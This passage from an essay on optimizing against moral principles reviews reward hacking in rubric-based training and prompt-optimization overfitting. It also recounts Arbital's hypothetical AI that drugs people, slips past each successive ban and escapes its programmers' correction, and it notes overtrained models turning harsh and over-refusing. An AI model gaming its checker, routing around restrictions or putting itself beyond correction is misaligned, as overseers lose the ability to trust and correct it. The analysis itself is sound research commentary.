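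Hu and Tang observed the selection of overrated cases in exploratory experiments. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and also checked each rewrite on 600 further questions. The first rewrite often helped, since the original instruction was a single sentence. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

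In a second, preplanned study, the loops kept the best of four rewrites whenever it scored better than the current instruction. When the loops used the same 16 test questions throughout, their final scores exceeded their accuracy on the further questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Performance did not always decline when it was overrated. In a question-sorting task, the smaller model improved by 13.7 points with 16 test items and by 24.2 with 256. In a task that involved sorting requests from bank customers, scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6, a drop small enough to be due to chance. An earlier experiment had suggested a larger loss on this task, but the planned study did not reproduce it.

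Stricter tests did not solve the problem. With 16 items, so few changes passed a standard significance test that using it sacrificed 7.4 points of real improvement for one model and 12.3 for another on sorting questions. Choosing a rewrite on half the items and confirming it on the other half did slightly worse on average than keeping the highest-scoring rewrite, though the difference could be due to chance.

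An overrated change may also lead the loop to reject later proposals that are better, because each one has to beat the current instruction's score, including the part due to luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, but they did not isolate how much it matters.

Testing a system's first and latest instructions on questions the loop has never used is a more reliable way to measure its improvement. With 64 such questions, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

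These loops are good evidence for regressional error, since much of the overrating came from using too few questions. They are weaker evidence about a principle that leaves something out, because a longer test would not reveal the omission.

### Training against written criteria

A rubric, which lists the criteria a good answer should meet, is closer to a stated principle. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and an AI checker marked which criteria an answer met. Three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

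Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the checker had newly started to credit and calculated the share of this credit that all three stronger models rejected. With a weak checker, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak checker scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

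The checker wrongly credited a few kinds of answer. Some met only one part of a two-part criterion, some only implied the required claim, and some discussed the topic generally without making the specific point. The proportions hardly changed during training, so the model was producing more of the same kinds of wrongly credited answer rather than new kinds.

Using the strong checker did not fix the flaws in the rubric. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the model trained with that checker, while judges who assessed the answers without rubrics preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of its gains came on criteria that reward an answer for including something.

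Moral principles can fail in both these ways, by being applied carelessly or by leaving something out. The parallel is imperfect because each rubric covers only one question, whereas a moral principle is supposed to cover many. Mahmoud and colleagues also define their main measure by wrongly credited criteria, so it shows that overvaluation errors grew but not how they compared with undervaluation errors.

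### Experiments with moral principles

A brief search found no experiment that optimizes against a moral principle and then compares how much the principle overrates and underrates the results, though a few experiments are similar.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes language models trained with feedback from another model, which judged answers by a list of written principles. Models trained too long sometimes became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added the same stock phrases to most replies. The paper identifies this as Goodhart's law. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help. The overrated replies were too severe rather than too permissive, which fits the earlier point that a mistaken principle can overrate condemning or punishing people.

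*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) also found that training on a single, very general principle, "do what's best for humanity", could produce a relatively harmless assistant. But the assistant was choosing among replies in a conversation, few of which could do much harm, so this result does not show what would happen if the same principle guided a government.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) used a moral classifier to steer programs that play text adventure games. The classifier labeled only 63.4% of cases correctly on a hard test of everyday morality. In one version, the program lost half a point for each act identified as immoral. It committed more immoral acts when the classifier identified them than when an infallible judge did, though still fewer than a program with no moral guidance. The classifier's mistakes also added noise that lowered the program's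 game score. However, the program's goal was to win the game within moral limits, not to find the act that the classifier rated highest.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) reports experiments in simple simulated environments that suggest dividing an agent's confidence among several moral theories can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from committing to one. Singh (2026) used an AI judge's ratings of moral reasoning to train language models in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, and concluded that the smallest had learned to talk morally without acting accordingly. Nobody had checked the judge's ratings against human moral judgments.

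## Which counterexamples to a moral principle matter most?

A moral principle can serve as a criterion of right action, which states what makes acts right or wrong, or as a target for choice, which ranks the options someone is choosing between. Any genuine counterexample refutes a criterion, however rare or strange the case. A counterexample to a target matters in proportion to both the chance that an optimizer acts on the error and the value lost if it does.

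The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare made a similar distinction in *Moral Conflicts* (1978). He imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who can judge every case on its merits using principles of unlimited detail. People have less time and knowledge, and they easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie does little harm. They need simple principles, learned so thoroughly that breaking one makes them feel guilty. For Hare, the right act is the one the archangel would choose, and the best simple principles are the ones that bring people's acts closest to those choices. By that standard, "Never lie" might be worth teaching, but it would still be false as a criterion of right action because the archangel would sometimes lie.

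A principle can also be correct about which acts are right but be a poor target to aim for. Even if utilitarianism is true, someone who tries to maximize happiness has to estimate how much happiness each act will produce, so the optimizer's curse applies.

### A test with four parts

The importance of a counterexample for choice is

(chance that the error changes the choice) × (average value lost when it does).

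Four features of the case help to estimate this:

1. Direction of the error. An overrated option can displace every good one. An underrated option usually has a close substitute, although not when good options are few or when people punish what the principle forbids.
2. Closeness to the top of the ranking. An overrated option does no harm unless it comes first among the options compared. An underrated option matters only if it would have come first with the correct rating.
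3. Reachability. The optimizer must be able to find the option and bring it about.
4. Size of the loss. This is the difference in true value between the option chosen and the one the optimizer would have chosen without the error.

If the option cannot come first, or nobody can bring it about, overrating it costs nothing, however large the error.

Suppose pleasure, pain, knowledge and autonomy all matter, but a council makes 1,000 decisions using a principle that counts only pleasure and pain. The council can always do nothing, which is worth 0. In this example, which uses invented figures, the principle leads to three errors.

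- Flattering propaganda gives 20 points of pleasure but misinforms people, so its true value is −20. It is available in 300 decisions. In 297 of them the council has a better-rated option, and in the other three its only alternative is to do nothing.
- Sedating the city through its water supply is rated 500 and has a true value of −500. It is available in one decision, where the best alternative is worth 60.
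- A library is the best option in 200 decisions, but the principle ranks it just below a runner-up that is worth 2 points less.

| Error | Decisions in which it occurs | Decisions it changes | Loss each time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda overrated | 300 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Sedation overrated | 1 | 1 | 560 | 560 |
| Library underrated | 200 | 200 | 2 | 400 |

The principle misjudges propaganda 300 times as often as sedation, yet the loss from propaganda is about a ninth as large. Someone who checked a random sample of the council's options would soon notice the propaganda and would probably miss the sedation. The library shows that direction alone does not determine how the errors rank. If the runner-up were worth 3 points less instead of 2, the loss from underrating the library would be 600, more than from either of the other errors.

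A wider search changes these totals. If the council finds a way to sedate the city in five of its decisions instead of one, and the best alternative is the same each time, the total loss from that error is 2,800. The propaganda may then cause no loss, because a wide search nearly always finds something rated above 20.

### Five famous cases

The best-known counterexamples to utilitarianism allege that it overrates something terrible. The best-known counterexample to Kant's ethics alleges that he underrated a lie.

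| Case and principle | Alleged error | Near the top of the ranking? | Reachable? | Loss if the critics are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility monster (maximize total well-being) | Overrates giving everything to one being | Yes, by stipulation | No known being qualifies | Nearly everyone's well-being |
| Experience machine (only pleasant experience is good) | Overrates life inside the machine | Yes | Not yet | A real life, or everyone's |
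| Transplant surgeon (maximize total well-being) | Overrates killing one patient to save five | Rarely, outside the stipulated case | Yes | A wrongful killing each time |
| Repugnant conclusion (maximize total well-being) | Overrates a vast population with lives barely worth living | Depends on what extra people cost | Partly | Most of what makes life good |
| Murderer at the door (never lie) | Underrates a lie that would save a life | The lie would come first if rated correctly | Yes | A life each time |

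#### The utility monster

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) introduced the utility monster, a creature that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarianism therefore seems to require everyone to give up everything for it. According to Dourado's *Building a better utility monster*, the standard reply is that no such creature exists or is even imaginable, so utilitarians can accept this verdict without practical consequences. If this reply is right, the case is unreachable and hardly matters for choice at present, but an unreachable counterexample can still refute a moral criterion.

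The monster may also be less far-fetched than it sounds, because it does not have to be happier than everybody else. Utilitarianism requires giving each unit of a resource to whoever gains most from it, so a being that always gained slightly more than anyone else from the next unit would end up with everything, even if its life was worse than ours throughout.

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell defends the utilitarian verdict by changing the monster's starting point. He imagines a being that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. Chappell finds it very plausible that the being should get any resources that nobody yet owns. He concedes that the verdict is much less obvious if existing people have to give up their own resources and die, but he still thinks it defensible. Critics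 may be favouring those who happen to hold the resources already.

If that is right, it is not absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's, and Nozick's case must seem damning for another reason. Chappell offers two explanations. One is that readers cannot imagine unlimited happiness, so they picture a creature that gets only a little happier as everyone else suffers. Utilitarianism also condemns that sacrifice, so the intuition does not conflict with utilitarianism. The other is that people give more weight to helping those who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Nozick's monster starts out comfortable, while Chappell's is the worst-off being in existence. If this second explanation is correct, utilitarianism may still be mistaken, but the mistake would also appear in ordinary choices between rich and poor, which are much easier to reach.

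Chappell also considers a harder case for his view. The monster's well-being is −220, and nine other people are at −200 each. There are ten resources, each of which can raise the monster's well-being by 2 points or another person's by 1. Giving all ten to the monster brings everyone to −200 and adds 20 points in total. Giving one to each individual adds only 11, yet some people prefer it. Chappell disagrees because the equal division doesn't account for the monster's greater need, but he allows that he might be wrong.

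#### The experience machine

Nozick's book also describes a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. If pleasant experience is the only good, a life in the machine can be better than any real one. Critics say hedonism overrates that life, because people also want to do things and to know the world as it is. Hedonists can answer that people reject the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the lives they already have, and that neither reaction shows that the machine is a bad choice.

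Nobody can build such a machine now. But a government that pursued only pleasure would have a strong reason to pay for the research, so which options are reachable depends partly on the optimizer's own efforts.

#### The transplant surgeon

A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and could save them by secretly killing a healthy visitor. If we count only lives, utilitarianism seems to recommend the killing. Utilitarians usually reply that the secret would probably get out and people would stop going to hospital, so in any realistic version the killing rates low on their principle. Critics then stipulate that nobody will find out.

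Hare answers two similar cases. In one, a sheriff hangs an innocent man for the general good, knowing that nobody will discover the man's innocence. In the other, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, shooting one innocent man would save nineteen others. Hare accepts that decent people find such acts repugnant, but argues that a utilitarian would want them to, because a firm aversion to killing innocent people leads to the best results in ordinary life. The repugnance does not show whether the utilitarian verdict on a bizarre case is right or wrong. A utilitarian can explain it as Hare does, and a critic can say that people recoil from the killing because it is wrong.

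Whoever is right about the stipulated case, a real surgeon would have to estimate the chance of being caught. People tend to get such estimates wrong in their own favour, as Hare says they do when a lie would be convenient. A surgeon who used utilitarianism as a target might therefore kill someone even though an archangel with the same principle would not. The surgeon would also usually have options that rate higher than killing, such as persuading more people to donate their organs after death.

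#### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit pointed out that if only total well-being matters, any population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living. Ten billion people at a well-being of 100 have the same total as a trillion people at 1, so a trillion and one people at 1 would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Those who accept it reply that a life barely worth living is still worth living, and that people wrongly picture it as miserable. They add that nobody has a reliable intuition for the difference between a billion and a trillion.

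An optimizer with limited resources might never choose Parfit's vast population. Suppose a person's well-being is the natural logarithm of *r*, where *r* is their resources divided by the amount that makes life just worth living. Suppose also that there are enough resources for a trillion people at *r* = 1.

| Resources per person (r) | Population | Well-being per person | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
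| 100 | 10 billion | 4.6 | 46 billion |
| 2.72 | 368 billion | 1 | 368 billion |
| 1.01 | 990 billion | 0.01 | 10 billion |

The total is highest when *r* is about 2.72. The population with lives barely worth living gets the lowest rating of the three, because nearly all the resources are used to bring people up to zero. Under these assumptions, critics should worry less about Parfit's own case than about the one in the middle row, where following the principle means giving up more than three quarters of each person's well-being to have more people.

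#### The murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay, Kant held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Critics say he underrates the lie. The lie has no close substitute, because saying nothing or shutting the door might give the friend away. The case is also reachable, since people who have hidden refugees have faced this choice.

Kant defended his verdict by arguing that a liar is answerable for whatever follows. The friend might have slipped out unnoticed, and then telling the murderer that he has left could send the murderer straight to him. Kant thought that someone who tells the truth is not to blame for what the murderer then does.

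Hare imagines a similar case at the Berlin Wall. He has hidden a young woman in his luggage to save her from the East German police, and the guards ask what is in it. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty when he does, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He keeps the principle against lying as a habit with exceptions but gives it up as a criterion.

#### What the sorting leaves undecided

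In all five cases, critics and defenders can agree about which option the principle ranks first and whether anyone can reach it. They disagree about the option's true value, which the four-part test takes as given. A hedonist would rank the experience machine first whether hedonism was right or wrong. People can use the test to find where an error would do the most harm, but they still need moral argument to decide whether there is one.

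### Do unrealistic cases count?

Hare thought philosophers relied too much on strange cases. He said that in choosing principles for everyday use, we should weight the good and bad effects in each kind of case by how likely it is to occur, rather than go through all the improbable situations that novelists and philosophers have dreamt up. He compared this with the rule of always wearing a seat belt. A belt can occasionally make things worse, such as when it holds an unconscious driver in a burning car. But if it reduces the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increases it in 5%, he thought wearing one was rational. By Hare's own formula, however, the rule would do more harm than good if the harm in the bad cases were more than 19 times the benefit in the good ones.

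He blames novelists for the opposite practice. D. H. Lawrence could make an unhappy result of marital fidelity seem ordinary, and readers then rejected the principle without asking how common such results were.

Hare set fantastic examples aside only when choosing which simple principles to teach. To judge an act, he said, we must still be willing to make the same judgment about a situation, even a purely hypothetical one, in which we occupy anyone else's position.

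Other philosophers, including Jakob Elster in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, have asked whether such examples are good evidence at all. Improbable Research's *Conceivabilism, inconceivabilism and someone with 200 arms and legs* (2015) reports that the cases at issue include human bodies with a spare pair of eyes in the shoulders. A philosopher might use this case to ask whether people with spare eyes would owe one to the blind. Critics of outlandish cases can object that principles are meant to guide action in this world and that our intuitions are unreliable about worlds very unlike it.

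Unrealistic cases vary widely. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, define fanciful examples as short, wholly invented ones that range from the unlikely to the wildly imaginative. The transplant surgeon is merely unlikely, while the utility monster may be impossible. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) defends imaginary cases and compares their faults with those of social science experiments. An experiment lacks internal validity if it doesn't show what it seems to show, and external validity if its result doesn't carry over to other settings. The paper argues that imaginary cases can have both faults, but that this isn't a decisive objection to using them. Chappell's suggestion that readers picture the wrong monster is a complaint about internal validity. Hare's complaint about the sheriff is closer to one about external validity, since he doubts that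 a feeling suited to ordinary killings is a guide to this one.

#### When the agent can bring the case about

Hare's reasoning about seat belts works because drivers do not pick their collisions, whereas an optimizer picks its cases by their ratings. Suppose 5% of options are bad, but a principle rates them above all the others. Someone who takes an option at random has a 5% chance of getting a bad one. Someone who takes the top-rated of ten has a 40% chance, and with fifty options the chance is 92%. Even if only one option in a million is bad, a search through a million options will find a bad one about 63% of the time. Taxpayers who switch to a "mixing bowl" partnership pick their cases in the same way.

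Hare's formula still holds for an optimizer, but the relevant probability is the chance that the optimizer will choose the case, not the chance that the case would arise by itself. Setting fantastic cases aside is good advice for a person with little power and few options, because the two probabilities are nearly the same. The advice can fail badly for a government or anyone else who can create new situations.

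Doubts about intuition still matter here, because we may be least able to judge the true value of the unusual options that a powerful agent could bring about. We therefore have reason to be unsure whether the principle is wrong about such an option, but that uncertainty doesn't justify letting anyone act on the rating.

### Repairing a principle from the top down

Once people find a serious overvaluation error, they can amend the principle. The optimizer then chooses whichever option the amended principle rates highest, and that option may be nearly the same as the previous one. Yudkowsky named this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment.

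In its main example, programmers give an AI system the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Once it can give people heroin, it plans to do so, and the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official list, and it starts to design a new one. When they ban drugging people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do the drugging, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise heroin to willing users. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes able to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer change its goal.

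Each ban works until the system gets new options. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the problem then returns. The system probably chose the banned behaviour because that behaviour scored highly under the system's goal, and a ban does not change the rest of the goal.

Arbital lists conditions for the problem to arise. Something must be searching for options that meet the original standard, and the options must be too varied for anyone to list all the near neighbours of the banned one. In noughts and crosses, we can ban the centre square and check all nine squares to confirm that no other move amounts to the same thing. The designers must also lack an exact account of what they want. A chess program doesn't need a list of forbidden moves, because its designers can define winning exactly. All these conditions usually hold when a determined optimizer uses a moral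 principle.

Correcting only some of a principle's errors can even make the choice worse. In the earlier example with 1,001 plans worth between −200 and 100, a principle overrated ten random plans by 300 points each and rated the rest correctly. Suppose people correct the rating of the top-rated plan, then the rating of the plan that now comes first, and so on.

| Overrated plans corrected | Average true value of the plan then chosen |
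|---|---|
| 0 | 73 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 5 | −64 |
| 9 | −173 |
| 10 | 100 |

The errors are all the same size, so the best of the overrated plans ranks first, and each correction moves a worse one to the top. Only the tenth correction helps. In the example of the secret police files, by contrast, a single correction removed nearly all the loss. People can tell which situation they are in only by looking at the new ranking, so they should test again from the top after each repair and whenever new options become available. Repairing the cause of the errors is better still, where people can find it. If a principle omits knowledge and autonomy, adding them corrects the rating of every plan that the omission affected.

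Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, defends the kind of exception that Arbital warns about. His example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward, such as creating 10^50 happy lives. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the highest expected value even when there is only a minute chance that the stranger is telling the truth. Birnbaum compares a moral theory to a line that people fit to their intuitions about cases. A straight line is simple, but simplicity does not have infinite weight, so the line may bend to avoid an absurd verdict in a few important cases. The amended principle would be to maximize expected value except in cases like the mugging.

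This is a top-down repair, since the cases that Birnbaum excludes are those with the largest payoffs. He grants that his proposal does not say exactly where the exception begins, and a commenter complains that it is hard to see what the proposal would change without a formula or a worked example. An exact boundary would also cause trouble, because an optimizer that searched through many gambles would find the one just outside the exception. If the exception covered only promises with less than a one in a billion chance of coming true, a promise with a one in 900 million chance could take first place.

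A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that sensible designers would tell a system to maximize something with a list of exceptions, because the approach looks doomed. That doubt is less reassuring for moral philosophy, where "maximize the good, but never by these means" is a common kind of view. The Arbital article suggests listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. Someone who applied this to a moral principle would use the principle only to rank kinds of act that people already understand well. Like pessimism, this would pass over good options that are new.

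### Searching for counterexamples by machine

Several recent projects use language models to look for faults in definitions or rules. They search for different things, and none starts from the options that a moral principle ranks first.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test and revise definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model described a realistic case that the current definition would misclassify, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated. Drucker and Mahowald sorted the valid counterexamples by whether the definition was too broad or too narrow, which resembles the distinction between overvaluation and undervaluation. The procedure allowed either kind and was not designed to find especially harmful errors.

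The early rounds found real faults. One definition described a game as an activity done for fun, and a model's counterexample was a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. All five human judges accepted the case. Over 50 rounds, however, the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, often by adding exceptions, and their accuracy stopped improving after the second round. These percentages come from a model acting as judge, which was more lenient than the human judges. It accepted 60% of a set of 60 counterexamples, while they accepted 32% on average. If a repair loop relies on such a judge, many of its revisions may address faults that don't exist.

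Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's costs. They selected the requests on which twelve language models disagreed most about which value to favour.

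Disagreement between models was a useful sign of failure. When five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, judges found that all five had failed to comply clearly with OpenAI's published specification in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they disagreed little. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to principles that conflict or have no clear meaning. Searching for disagreement uncovered both harmful answers and needless refusals. But it would miss any error that all the models shared, which could include a principle's worst overvaluation errors.

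In *Penumbra*, Rhodes (2026) uses a program to search for the line between obeying a rule and breaking it. The program edits an answer a few words at a time until the verdict of two AI evaluators changes. For example, two answers to a client's question about a company might both mention its risks, but one leaves out the company's dependence on a few customers, which the adviser knew about. That answer breaks the rule against leaving out important information. From 60 rules for a financial adviser, the program produced 144 such pairs, which differed by a median of 14 words. Its objective was to cover as many different ways of breaking each rule as possible in the fewest attempts.

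Errors in cases near the line don't necessarily do much harm. But they matter for rules that only permit or forbid, because someone who wants the most profitable permitted act will often choose one that is barely permitted. Rhodes has not yet compared the evaluators' verdicts with human ones, and a separate AI detector gave a different verdict on 41% of the supposedly compliant answers.

Only one of these searches aims mainly at the size of the loss. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares a simulated central planner with a market-based alternative. A program varies ten conditions to find those under which the planner does worst relative to the alternative, measured chiefly by lost welfare. That objective is close to the fourth part of the test, although it is applied to an economic institution, not a moral principle. The program took only 18 steps for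 each type of simulated world and never restarted from a different point, so it could have missed much worse conditions.
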